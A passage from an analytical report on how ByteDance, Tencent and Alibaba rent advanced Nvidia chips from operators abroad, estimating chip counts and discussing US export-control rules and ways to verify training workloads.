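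The approaches also differ on whether to allow inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a proposed international agreement that would restrict large training runs and allow inference, and a license for a Chinese tenant could do the same. The November rule does not exempt inference, and its preamble mentions both training and running advanced models. One reason for the stricter approach is that inference has become central to training, according to *The H20 Problem* by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Developers now have a model attempt a task many times, grade the attempts and adjust the model's weights to favor the better ones. Producing the attempts is inference, so a company permitted to do only inference could still do much of the work of improving a model.

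### What customer checks would reveal

The Center for a New American Security fellow denies that identity checks amount to surveillance, arguing that a cloud company could collect customers' details and report suspicious activity, as banks do, without reading anyone's data. But the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, judged in 2024 that such checks conflict with other rules, including privacy rules, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026). Moolenaar and Gottheimer's bill addresses part of this problem. Its sponsors say that American providers currently face serious legal risks if they disclose customers' records to the government.

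A stronger objection from supporters of closing the access is that private companies are poor guardians. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations points to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. According to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire 2026), which is based partly on New York Times reporting, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a newly registered Singapore firm became its owner. It had no customers and no experience of running data centers, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. By McGuire's account, Alibaba nevertheless committed to become its main customer, and Megaspeed raised billions of dollars and spent them on chips. Suppliers shipped the chips without a license because the buyer was Singaporean on paper. Jensen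 Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, told senators that he hadn't known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

If that account is right, the checks failed where a few simple questions about money and ownership should have raised doubts, which is a strong argument against relying on sellers to vet voluntarily. A legal duty with government inspections might work better, but BIS would need people to enforce it, and Tan cites Government Accountability Office findings that the agency already struggles to police hardware exports.

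Identity checks add little when the customer leases openly, as in the case of Aolani, which knows that its customer is ByteDance. A license that allowed only some uses would require someone to know what ByteDance does with the chips.

### Telling training from other work

An operator could notice a large training run without reading the customer's files. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions the number of chips in use, a steady load near their maximum and the pattern of traffic between them. Chips used for inference, which answer users' requests, are more likely to be busy by day and quieter at night. Other signs are less useful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that the numerical precision of the calculations doesn't reliably separate training from inference, because developers have trained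 large models at low precision too. Power use alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

Software that combines such signs can recognize training when the customer cooperates. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no systematic test of what happens when somebody disguises the work. Two months later, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* presented one, in which operators tried to fool software that relied on physical readings Nvidia chips always make available. Assuming that operators will try to deceive the software is harsh but reasonable here, since an operator that depends on one tenant for its income may prefer not to know what that tenant is running.

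Confidential computing could help with verification as well as hinder it, because a customer can use it to prove particular facts about a job to the operator or a regulator without revealing code or data. The customer would have to agree to this, but BIS could make agreement a condition of a license.

A harder problem is that recommender systems also need training. Software that separates training from inference would flag both a new language model and an update to TikTok's video ranking, but the November rule treats the two very differently. An operator would have to tell the two kinds of training apart or rely on the tenant's description.

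### Whether customers would split their jobs

A tenant could also stay below a threshold by renting from several operators. Suppose Willow Lake, the hypothetical Shenzhen company, needs 1,000 B200s and rents 250 from each of four operators. Each contract is for 9 million TPP, under the limit of 12 million, but the total is 36 million. The rule counts linked data centers together, as Morrison Foerster explains, but an operator may not know about the other three contracts. Shell companies can make it harder to spot that the customer is the same.

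Willow Lake could spread inference over four sites with almost no loss, but training one model across them would be much less efficient. It could instead train the model with one operator for a month, then copy the unfinished model to the next operator and continue there. This would evade a cap on the total computing that any one operator supplies for a model, but not a cap on cluster size, because every stage needs a large cluster. A cap on cluster size is therefore harder to evade for frontier training than for any other job.

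Supporters of licensing think regulators can detect when customers still split training among providers. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Seferis and Fist argued in 2025 that this is possible if each operator can classify its own workloads. Someone would still have to collect and match the reports from every operator, and the governments of the countries where they operate may not want to share them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* presents a more skeptical view, noting that classification becomes less accurate when a customer splits training among providers.

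### The disputed facts

Those who would allow the practice, license it or close it disagree partly about values and partly about these questions of fact:

1. How many advanced chips can ByteDance use outside China, and how many of them are already running?
2. How many can Alibaba and Tencent use, and on what terms?
3. Are these chips in clusters large enough to train a frontier model, and have the companies used them for that?
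4. Can a company take a model that it has trained abroad beyond the reach of US and host-country authorities?
5. Which existing data centers does the November 2026 rule reach, and what must they do to keep their Chinese customers?
6. How much would the loss of rented chips slow the three companies, given the chips they have or can get at home?

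## ByteDance's chips in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and the United States

ByteDance's largest known deployment outside China is the cluster that Aolani planned in Malaysia, and nearly everything publicly known about it traces back to one article. On 12 March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that ByteDance was working with Aolani to deploy about 500 Blackwell systems with roughly 36,000 B200 chips. Reuters covered the story the same day but could not immediately verify it. ByteDance and Nvidia had not answered Reuters' questions by then, although Nvidia defended the deal to Tom's Hardware.

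The evidence for ByteDance's chips abroad is good at one site, in Norway, and much weaker elsewhere.

### The Malaysian plan

The number of chips depends on what a "system" is. Tom's Hardware identifies the systems as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack that links 72 Blackwell chips so that a program can use them much like one very large processor. Five hundred of these racks hold 36,000 chips, which matches the Journal's figure, while 500 ordinary eight-chip servers would hold only 4,000. A GB200 is a module that combines two B200-type chips with a general-purpose processor, so reports that mention either B200s or GB200s can describe the same hardware.

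The Journal put the likely hardware cost at more than $2.5 billion if the plan went through, according to The Standard's *Chinas ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips WSJ reports*. That is about $5 million per rack, or $69,000 per chip, including its share of the rack. Tom's Hardware adds that initial payments had reportedly been made, so the project was probably past the discussion stage by March. It doesn't give the size of the payments or a delivery date.

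Aolani had already been leasing a smaller deployment of H100 servers in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025. It told the Journal that it operated about $100 million of hardware in all. If each H100 costs $30,000 to $40,000, including its share of a server and network, the deployment had at most roughly 2,500 to 3,300 H100s. Tom's Hardware suspects that the H100s were a trial to check that ByteDance could use the machines remotely and that US regulators would not object, but the only evidence it offers is the order of events.

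### Who owns, pays for and controls the chips

Aivres, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, supplies the racks to Aolani. Aolani owns and operates them, and ByteDance only rents the computing power, so the license requirement for buyers with Chinese parent companies did not stop the deal. Tom's Hardware notes that ByteDance is on neither the Entity List nor the US list of military end users, so having it as a tenant was not an automatic warning sign for suppliers.

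Aolani has its headquarters in Singapore and a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Aivres would have needed a license to sell to Aolani if Aolani's ultimate parent had been in China. The known investor, K3 Ventures, is Singaporean, but Cayman companies don't have to publish lists of their shareholders, so outsiders can't easily check who the other investors are.

Tom's Hardware could not establish who was funding the expansion. Banks could have lent the money for the hardware, a supplier could have agreed to wait for payment, or ByteDance could have paid much of its rent in advance. If ByteDance did pay in advance, it carries much of an owner's financial risk, which would make Aolani's statement that its customers have no claims over the chips less significant.

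In September 2026 Aolani announced an expansion agreement with Nvidia that included "a revenue-sharing and credit-support model", according to its press release, *Aolani Collaborates With NVIDIA to Expand AI Factory Infrastructure Across Southeast Asia* (2026), which LiveNews.co.nz published. Credit support usually means that a financially stronger company backs a weaker one's borrowing. If that is the case here, Nvidia would be helping Aolani pay for Nvidia's own chips and would earn a share of the rent. Aolani did not publish the terms or connect them to the cluster the Journal had described.

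Day-to-day control probably follows the usual pattern of a dedicated lease. Aolani told Reuters in March that it aimed to serve multiple companies across Asia and globally. If it succeeds, it will depend less on ByteDance and can more easily refuse its requests.

### What Aolani has installed since March

Aolani has not published how many chips it has running. In the September release, it said it expected to deploy 22,000 Blackwell Ultra chips, the generation that includes the B300, in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027. This would bring its total to over 48,000 chips.

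Without the 22,000, the total is a little over 26,000, which should include the older H100s. That is about 10,000 fewer chips than the cluster planned for ByteDance alone, so unless Aolani counts its chips in an unusual way, it had not installed the whole cluster by September. The partners may have reduced the plan or moved part of it into 2027. Some of the 26,000 may also have been on order rather than installed.

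Aolani's electricity figures suggest a delay. The company put its total capacity, including the 22,000 new chips, at more than 100 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per chip. Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026) reports that Aolani said in October it had committed to about 80 megawatts in Malaysia for 2026. At 2.1 kilowatts each, that is enough for about 38,000 chips, close to the 36,000 in the Journal's story. The space and power for the cluster may therefore have been on the way even if the chips had not all arrived. But the match could be a coincidence, since Aolani did not name ByteDance in either announcement and said it would serve startups and local businesses as well as large AI companies.

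Xinhua also reports that Aolani signed letters of intent for another 500 megawatts in Malaysia, with operations to begin in the second half of 2027. That would be enough for roughly 240,000 chips, several times all the others linked to ByteDance abroad. These chips should not be added to ByteDance's total, because letters of intent usually don't bind the parties, and these covered data center space rather than chips. Nvidia has also since suspended server shipments to Malaysia, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026).

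### Norway and Iceland

The best-documented chips are in Glomfjord, Norway, in a data center of the British AI cloud company Nscale. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) describes a $105 million loan agreement that Nscale had to file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission as it prepared to sell shares in New York. The loan, for which Macquarie Bank is the agent, finances 2,304 B200s. The agreement also names a contract, signed in June 2025 and restated that September, under which Nscale sells cloud services to Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd., a company in Singapore.

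The Financial Times identified Spring as a ByteDance subsidiary and reported that it used the Norwegian data center to access chips it could not buy in China. The number and type of chips come from an official filing, but the link to ByteDance comes only from the newspaper, since neither the loan agreement nor Nscale's prospectus mentions ByteDance. According to Tom's Hardware, Spring accounted for about $24 million of Nscale's $33 million revenue in 2025, so ByteDance was already paying for computing that year.

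The loan also shows how an operator can finance chips for a Chinese tenant. Macquarie and any other lenders provided about $46,000 per chip. They presumably expected to be repaid from Spring's contract, since the agreement names it. Aolani may have financed its racks the same way, but it is a private company and has published no comparable documents.

ByteDance may have rented more chips from Nscale by 2026. Nscale earned $140.6 million in the first half of that year, with 52 percent, or about $73 million, coming from its largest customer, according to Fortune's reading of the prospectus. If that customer was ByteDance, and it still rented only the 2,304 chips, it was paying about $63,000 a year per chip. That is almost the full hardware price implied by the Malaysian plan, and long leases rarely cost so much. Either ByteDance was renting more chips by then or another company had become the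 largest customer.

Iceland could account for some of the difference. ByteDance leases capacity from Nscale in both Iceland and Norway, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026), which doesn't give the number of chips in either country. The $3 billion covers agreements at different stages with ByteDance, Tencent and other Chinese customers. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) attributes the figure to unnamed sources cited by the Financial Times and labels it a rumor. The loan for the Norwegian chips was only $105 million, so most of the $3 billion is probably for other capacity, including some for ByteDance.

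### Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil and Johor

ByteDance was in talks to use more than 7,000 B200s at a data center in Indonesia, according to The Decoder, which cites an earlier Wall Street Journal report. In March 2026, The Decoder and Tom's Hardware both described the cluster as a possibility, and neither named the operator. At the Malaysian price per chip, the hardware would cost about $490 million. Tencent's reported lease from Nscale in Indonesia is for about 6,000 GB300s, a different chip, so it does not show that ByteDance's cluster went ahead.

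Thailand has approved by far the largest sum, 842 billion baht ($24.8 billion) in 2026 for a TikTok digital infrastructure project to add servers, according to Yicai Global. That is nearly ten times the cost of the Malaysian hardware. If TikTok spent all of it on Blackwell chips at the Malaysian price, it would get more than 350,000.

TikTok is very unlikely to spend all the money on accelerators. A video service needs huge amounts of storage and many ordinary processors, and a project of this size normally includes buildings and power equipment too. Yicai Global doesn't report how many accelerators are planned. TikTok's recommender system and AI features make it likely that the project will include some, and even a tenth of the money would pay for about 36,000 at that price. The share spent on accelerators is therefore a major unknown in any estimate of ByteDance's future computing abroad.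 Approval of an investment also only permits a company to build, and companies can spread such sums over many years.

Data center expert Chen Jingwei told Yicai that Chinese internet companies were building in Southeast Asia because online shopping was driving strong local demand and because the US bans exports of advanced chips to China. Either reason could apply to the Thai project. Sellers need a license to supply TikTok with advanced American chips, so any such chips there would more likely belong to an operator than to TikTok.

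ByteDance is considering a second phase of its data center project at Pecém, a port in the northeastern Brazilian state of Ceará, and is seeking developers, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly weighs expanding its Brazil data center project* (2026). The project is large, but the plan is not evidence of a cluster of accelerators there.

ByteDance has invested in Malaysia beyond the Aolani deal. *Malaysia's Data Center Boom*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists ByteDance and Microsoft among the companies spending billions of dollars on data centers in the southern state of Johor for AI, cloud computing and other services. Some of that spending may pay for space where Aolani or another operator installs its chips, so adding it to the $2.5 billion could count the same project twice.

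A customer's address doesn't show where its chips are. ByteDance's subsidiary Spring is in Singapore, but the chips covered by its contract in Norway are above the Arctic Circle. ByteDance also has an AI team in Singapore, which can use computers in Malaysia or Europe over the network. Neither the subsidiary nor the team therefore shows that ByteDance has a large cluster in Singapore itself.

### Chips rented in the United States

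In June 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that ByteDance was also renting advanced Nvidia chips inside the United States from the American cloud company Oracle. The 2009 letter's reasoning applied to these rentals too.

Oracle already hosted TikTok's American user data, so its work for ByteDance included storage and video recommendations as well as any training of AI models. Even if the companies published Oracle's total sales to ByteDance, readers could not tell from the total how many H100s the Seed researchers could use.

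In January 2026 ByteDance gave up control of TikTok's US operations to a joint venture. Oracle is one of the venture's main investors, and ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20 percent. The chips that rank videos for American users now serve a company that ByteDance doesn't control, so they should no longer be counted as ByteDance's. But the deal concerned TikTok, so it would not by itself have ended a separate contract under which another part of ByteDance rented chips to develop models. A report from 2024 can't show whether such a contract still exists, and ByteDance may since have moved the work to Malaysia or Norway.

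### What ByteDance spends

ByteDance does not trade on a stock exchange, and estimates of its capital spending (what it pays for long-lasting assets such as servers and buildings) come from unnamed people. These estimates rose quickly in 2026:

| Reported | Capital spending for 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 160 billion yuan for AI | Preliminary plan |
| May 2026 | More than 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion) | Revised plan |
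| September 2026 | Up to $70 billion | Under consideration |

Feng (2026) gives the first two figures in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*. One of Feng's sources attributed the increase partly to rising memory chip prices, so some of the extra money would not buy more computing. Dina (2026) gives the third as a yearly sum in *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year*. 凤凰网's *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款，为今年亚洲第二大美元贷款* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, assigns that sum to 2026 and says it would be more than double the spending of 2025, which would put 2025 spending below $35 billion. The jump from $30 billion to $70 billion within four months suggests that the two figures may not cover the same things.

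ByteDance also planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026, but that plan depended on being able to buy them in China. Feng writes that by May, Beijing had not yet allowed local companies to import the H200, but The Decoder reports that China approved imports of more than 400,000 in January. If Feng is right, ByteDance could not spend much of this budget at home in early 2026, which gave it another reason to rent abroad.

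None of these figures separates spending in China from spending abroad. Revenue is a weak guide to the split, because ByteDance need not spend where it earns, and the chips it most wants are easier to use outside China. Markets outside China brought in about 25 percent of its revenue in 2024, 30 percent in 2025 and over 30 percent in the first half of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026), which cites The Information. If capital spending followed the same split, 30 percent would mean $9 billion abroad under the May plan and $21 billion under the September plan.

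The $29.6 billion loan is also weak evidence about ByteDance's chips abroad. Citigroup and JPMorgan coordinated the loan, which would run for three years with an option to extend to five, although the parties had not signed it when Dina wrote. Dollars are convenient for buying equipment and paying rent abroad, but ByteDance said only that the loan was for general corporate purposes, and Dina mentions custom chips and Qualcomm's inference chips among the things it is buying.

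Capital spending figures may also leave out these rental deals. When Aolani buys a rack, the purchase belongs in Aolani's accounts, and ByteDance pays rent over several years. ByteDance could therefore gain access to billions of dollars' worth of chips abroad while reporting little capital spending there.

Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, estimate that China has over 24 gigawatts of data centers and that the largest tenant leases a fifth of this. ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026), a Russian-language article on the same research, identifies the tenant as ByteDance. Its share is nearly 5 gigawatts, and the 80 megawatts that Aolani had committed to in Malaysia for 2026 is less than 2 percent of that. Much of the Chinese capacity runs ordinary servers and less advanced chips, so the comparison understates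 what ByteDance can do abroad, but most of its computing is clearly in China.

ByteDance's spending on Nvidia chips may now fall. The company is moving part of its 2027 budget for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers, according to two sources in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report of 2 December. It had not decided how much to move, but it plans to spend more on chips of its own design and to keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon.

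### How many chips in all

| Place and operator | Chips | Cost | Stage and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, Aolani | H100s, number unpublished | Within Aolani's $100 million of hardware | Reported in use since February 2025 | The Decoder |
| Malaysia, Aolani | About 36,000 B200s | Over $2.5 billion | Planned in March 2026, with initial payments reported; delivery unconfirmed | Tom's Hardware |
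| Norway, Nscale | 2,304 B200s | $105 million loan | Contract in a filing, 2025; press reports of use | Dina |
| Iceland, Nscale | Unknown | Part of about $3 billion for several customers | Leased, according to a report of December 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Indonesia, operator unknown | Over 7,000 B200s | Unknown | In talks as of March 2026 | The Decoder |
| Thailand, TikTok project | Servers; accelerators unknown | 842 billion baht | Approved in 2026 | Yicai Global |
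| Brazil, Pecém | Accelerators unknown | Unknown | Second phase considered in November 2026 | TechNode |
| United States, Oracle | Unknown | Unknown | Reported in use in 2024; present state unknown | The Information |

ByteDance probably uses between 5,000 and 28,000 chips already running in Norway and at Aolani, plus an unknown number in Iceland. The lower figure is better supported. It combines the 2,304 chips in Norway with Aolani's older H100s, assuming ByteDance uses nearly all of those H100s. The higher figure also includes the Norway chips, but assumes that Aolani had installed about 26,000 chips by September and that ByteDance rents all of them.

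Counting plans as well gives a much higher total of about 57,000, made up of Aolani's intended 48,000, the Norwegian chips and the 7,000 discussed for Indonesia. This assumes that every plan goes ahead and that Aolani has no other customer, so it almost certainly overcounts these deployments. Adding the Journal's 36,000 to Aolani's 48,000 would also be wrong, because the second figure probably includes at least part of the first.

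The range of 5,000 to 57,000 chips is wide mainly because Aolani's customers, its deliveries and the outcome of the March plan are uncertain. Each could change the count by thousands. Any accelerators in Iceland, Thailand or the United States would add to the count.

A count by site may miss many chips. King's lowest estimate was that all Chinese companies together rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. Even 57,000 Blackwell chips, at 2.3 H100s each, equal only about 130,000 H100s, or a fifth of that estimate. Unless the other Chinese companies together rent several times as much as ByteDance, either King's estimate is too high or the press has not reported many of the rented chips.

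## Alibaba's and Tencent's chips in Japan, Southeast Asia and the Middle East

Alibaba has contracts to use about as many chips abroad as ByteDance, and Tencent has contracts for perhaps twice as many. Tencent's deals became public through press reports that cited unnamed sources. Much of the evidence on Alibaba comes from the internal records of Megaspeed, the Singapore operator that US officials suspect of passing chips to China. For both companies, there is far better evidence that the contracts exist than that the chips are running.

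### Datasection in Osaka and Sydney

The Japanese company Datasection switched from marketing services to AI infrastructure in 2024, according to Benzinga (2025). By December 2025 it had announced deals for 15,000 Blackwell chips for data centers in Osaka and Sydney, describing their future user only as "one of the world's largest cloud-service providers". Barron's then named the customer as Tencent, relying on a person who had learned of the connection through business dealings, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*.

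About a week later, the Financial Times reported, as quoted by Wccftech, that Datasection had won contracts worth more than $1.2 billion from one large customer for a significant portion of the 15,000 chips. People familiar with the matter said that the customer was Tencent and that it dealt with Datasection through a third party. Datasection could therefore truthfully say that it had no contract with Tencent, but its chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, said, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable.

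The contract values are consistent with a dedicated lease. The contracts came to $80,000 per chip if they covered all 15,000 chips, and more if they covered fewer. The planned Blackwell racks in Malaysia cost about $69,000 per chip, so one customer would be paying for Datasection's hardware and some of its running costs.

Nobody in these reports accused Tencent or Datasection of breaking the law. OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, notes that the arrangement did not violate the rules then in force. Nvidia defended the arrangement with the same "by design" statement it later used for ByteDance's cluster at Aolani.

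It is less clear how many of the chips were running. Benzinga's summary of the Financial Times places B200s in a data center near Osaka and describes Tencent as already using them. *Tencent uses Datasection’s Osaka and Sydney data centers* (2025), a news summary reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, puts the number at "thousands". However, Telecompaper's *DataSection deploys Nvidia B300 GPU servers to Japan's first AI data centre* reports that in 2026 Datasection was only beginning to receive B300 servers from the manufacturer Compal. The servers were for what Datasection called Japan's first dedicated AI data center, which was not yet operating. If that is the Osaka site, the December accounts were premature or described a small early installation. If it is another site, Datasection has more capacity than the 2025 reports covered, but nothing links the additional chips to Tencent.

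Datasection plans to install 4,696 B200s near Bangkok for a customer based in the United States, according to Telecompaper's *DataSection to deploy 4,696 Nvidia B200 GPUs at Thailand AI data centre*. This expansion therefore does not belong in Tencent's total.

### Tencent's deal with Oracle

Tencent's largest reported deal is with Oracle, the American cloud company that also rented chips to ByteDance. *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent* (Patrizio, 2026) describes a five-year, $7 billion agreement for about 100,000 AI accelerators in Oracle's Southeast Asian data centers. Tencent would pay an estimated 30 percent, or $2.1 billion, in advance, according to *Tencent Secures $7 Billion Oracle Cloud Deal to Access AI Chips* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

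Downing (2026), in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, points out that neither Tencent nor Oracle has said which chips Tencent is renting. The price works out at $70,000 per chip over five years, or about $1.60 an hour, which Downing puts at 43 percent below the standard rate for an H100. If Oracle paid as much for Blackwell chips as the Malaysian racks were expected to cost, five years of rent would cover the hardware and leave almost nothing for electricity, buildings or profit. A large customer that pays in advance can expect a discount, but Oracle is unlikely to give one that eliminates its profit. Many of the chips are therefore probably older or cheaper than Blackwells, and some may come from another maker, such as AMD.

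The deal may therefore add much less computing power than one would expect from the number of chips. A hundred thousand H100s have the same combined TPP as about 44,000 B200s.

ChinaTechNews reports that Tencent's capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 rose 176 percent from a year earlier, to 53 billion yuan ($7.5 billion), mainly because of advance payments for AI computing and data center infrastructure. The figure doesn't separate spending in China from spending abroad, and the Oracle deal became public only in October, so some or all of the money may have gone elsewhere.

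Tencent has also reportedly leased about 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia from Nscale, the British operator of ByteDance's chips in Norway.

### How Alibaba rented from Megaspeed

Alibaba's main known access to chips abroad is through Apex Enterprise Solutions, a subsidiary it set up in Singapore in July 2023. Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024, according to Bloomberg reporting recounted in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026). A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that Megaspeed rented AI computing power to Alibaba under this agreement. Apex paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in advance on 18 June 2024, and customs data indicate that Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week.

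The person close to Alibaba called the payment a deposit. The payment also fits an arrangement that two people described to the New York Times, according to *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026). In that arrangement, Alibaba's commitment as a customer let an operator raise money for Nvidia chips and install them in other companies' data centers, where Alibaba and its customers could use them.

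Alibaba also obtained a claim on the hardware. On the day of the payment, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged computing and network equipment to Apex as security for certain obligations. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found the pledge in corporate records, which listed it as still active in November 2026. Aolani says ByteDance has no such claim on its chips. Alibaba's lease was therefore closer to ownership than ByteDance's, although Apex would probably have needed a US license to take possession of the machines.

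The best evidence of the scale is a set of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 that Reuters reviewed, described in AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). They total $13.3 billion. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that this total includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals, so it is not the value of the chips Megaspeed bought or rented out. Reuters could not establish which deals Megaspeed had fulfilled. The records list Apex as a customer but do not identify who ultimately used the computing power.

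### From contracts to chips

The records give quantities in "modules" and "systems" rather than chips, but many entries contain enough information to estimate the number of chips. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest entries.

Speedmatrix ordered 249 GB300 modules in July 2025 for $804 million. At $3.2 million each, these must be whole racks of 72 chips. Separately, Apex signed a supplementary agreement worth $1.1 billion for 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity, due by 28 February 2026. One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. The rated speed of a GB300 rack at 16 bits, without the sparsity shortcut, is 180 petaflops:

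44,820 ÷ 180 = 249 racks, and 249 × 72 = 17,928 chips

The exact match makes it very likely that Speedmatrix ordered those racks for Alibaba.

Apex also had an agreement for 2,248 modules, and Speedmatrix bought 2,248 H200 servers. According to the records, the agreement was worth $445 million and the servers $547 million. That is about $243,000 per server, a normal price for a machine with eight chips, so the servers would hold 17,984 H200s. A lease would normally cover the cost of the hardware, so the $445 million is probably a deposit or only part of the rent.

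Two much larger entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems. Both work out to about $3.45 million per unit, again roughly the price of a rack, which suggests that Alibaba was funding most or all of the hardware. If the two entries are for different racks, they cover about 76,000 chips. But both amend the same agreement, which runs to March 2028, so one may partly or wholly replace the other. The listed purchases also include no Blackwell order close to that size.

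An Indonesian project for Apex covers 625 systems for about $340 million. If these are eight-chip servers, it comes to 5,000 chips.

Megaspeed's hardware orders provide a check on these figures. Assuming eight chips per server and 72 per rack, the listed entries cover:

| Chip | Recorded quantity | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3,450 servers | 27,600 |
| H200 | 3,066 servers | 24,528 |
| H800, a version of the H100 made for China | 166 units | 1,328 |
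| GB200 | 85 racks | 6,120 |
| GB300 | 249 racks | 17,928 |
| Total | | 77,504 |

The table includes the GB200 racks because Megaspeed's Thai subsidiary agreed to buy parts for them, with installation in Bangkok scheduled for April 2025. The total counts every order as delivered.

That is doubtful for the GB300s. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list in June 2025, a month before the order, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Speedmatrix ordered the chips from Aivres, the server maker that also supplies Aolani, rather than directly from Nvidia. Aivres may have had chips in stock, or Nvidia may have stopped the shipment. AsiaOne reports that Nvidia was still doing due diligence on Aivres in December 2026 and did not plan to sell to it.

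In May 2025 Megaspeed recorded a seven-year, $897 million agreement with YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate, for 96 megawatts of data center capacity. At the 2.1 kilowatts per chip implied by Aolani's plans, that is enough for about 46,000 chips. A proposed deal with Computility Technology would have added 100 megawatts during 2026.

Five people told the New York Times that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at YTL's data center in Johor. The Straits Times lists monthly service agreements with Apex worth about $14 million to $16 million each in late 2024. Tencent's Oracle deal priced chips at $1.60 an hour, and Downing's comparison implies a standard H100 rate of $2.80. If Alibaba paid a rate in that range, each agreement would cover about 7,000 to 14,000 chips. This estimate is rough because those are 2026 prices, but the June 2024 deposit suggests a similar number. At the price Megaspeed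 paid for H100 servers, $474 million would buy about 15,600 chips.

### What is alleged about Megaspeed and what officials have found

Chips that Megaspeed bought for data centers in Malaysia count as overseas chips only if they stayed there. Two people told the New York Times that chips meant for such data centers were sometimes smuggled into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the records Reuters reviewed do not show hardware reaching China.

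The US government has not publicly found that Apex diverted chips. On 23 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Apex, Megaspeed and five related companies to the Entity List because they posed a significant risk of being involved in diversion, according to Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown*. Listing a company for that risk requires less evidence than finding that it smuggled chips. Bloomberg could not determine why the agency listed Apex in particular. Even without a finding of smuggling, BIS will presumably refuse licenses to sell controlled technology to any of the seven.

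*Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026) reports that Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted any of the advanced chips that US export rules restrict. Alibaba didn't deny in that statement that it rented computing from Megaspeed.

Some other claims about the relationship are harder to assess. In May 2026 Culper Research, an investment firm that had bet on a fall in Nvidia's share price, alleged that Alibaba might have used Apex to channel billions of dollars into Megaspeed's chip purchases. The corporate records and Reuters' documents have since supported the claim that Apex made large payments, which Reuters puts at about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies. Those other companies may have provided Alibaba with chips that don't appear in Megaspeed's records.

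Nvidia's sales team introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang, who later led Megaspeed, months before the US export controls of October 2022, according to three people cited in The Information's *Nvidia Introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang for Workaround on U.S. Export Controls*. US officials have reportedly identified Alice Huang as a Chinese intelligence asset. Reuters could not verify the alleged links to the Chinese government, and China denies them. Reports about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang led him to resign as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, but Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later.

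The New York Times also reported that Alibaba had co-founded Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou with strong ties to China's military. Its researchers have worked on automating cyberattacks and simulating war games. Supporters of the restrictions warn about this kind of military link, but the newspaper said it was unclear whether any of Megaspeed's chips had gone from Alibaba to the lab. Alibaba called the report groundless.

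Megaspeed's link to Tencent is unproven. *The Information*'s "How Jensen Huang's Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang Enabled $7 Billion-Plus Nvidia" puts the chip shipments that the Huangs' relationship facilitated at $7.5 billion or more, about three times the value of Megaspeed's largest listed hardware orders. Megaspeed may therefore have had large customers that do not appear in the published entries.

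### Public clouds and the Middle East

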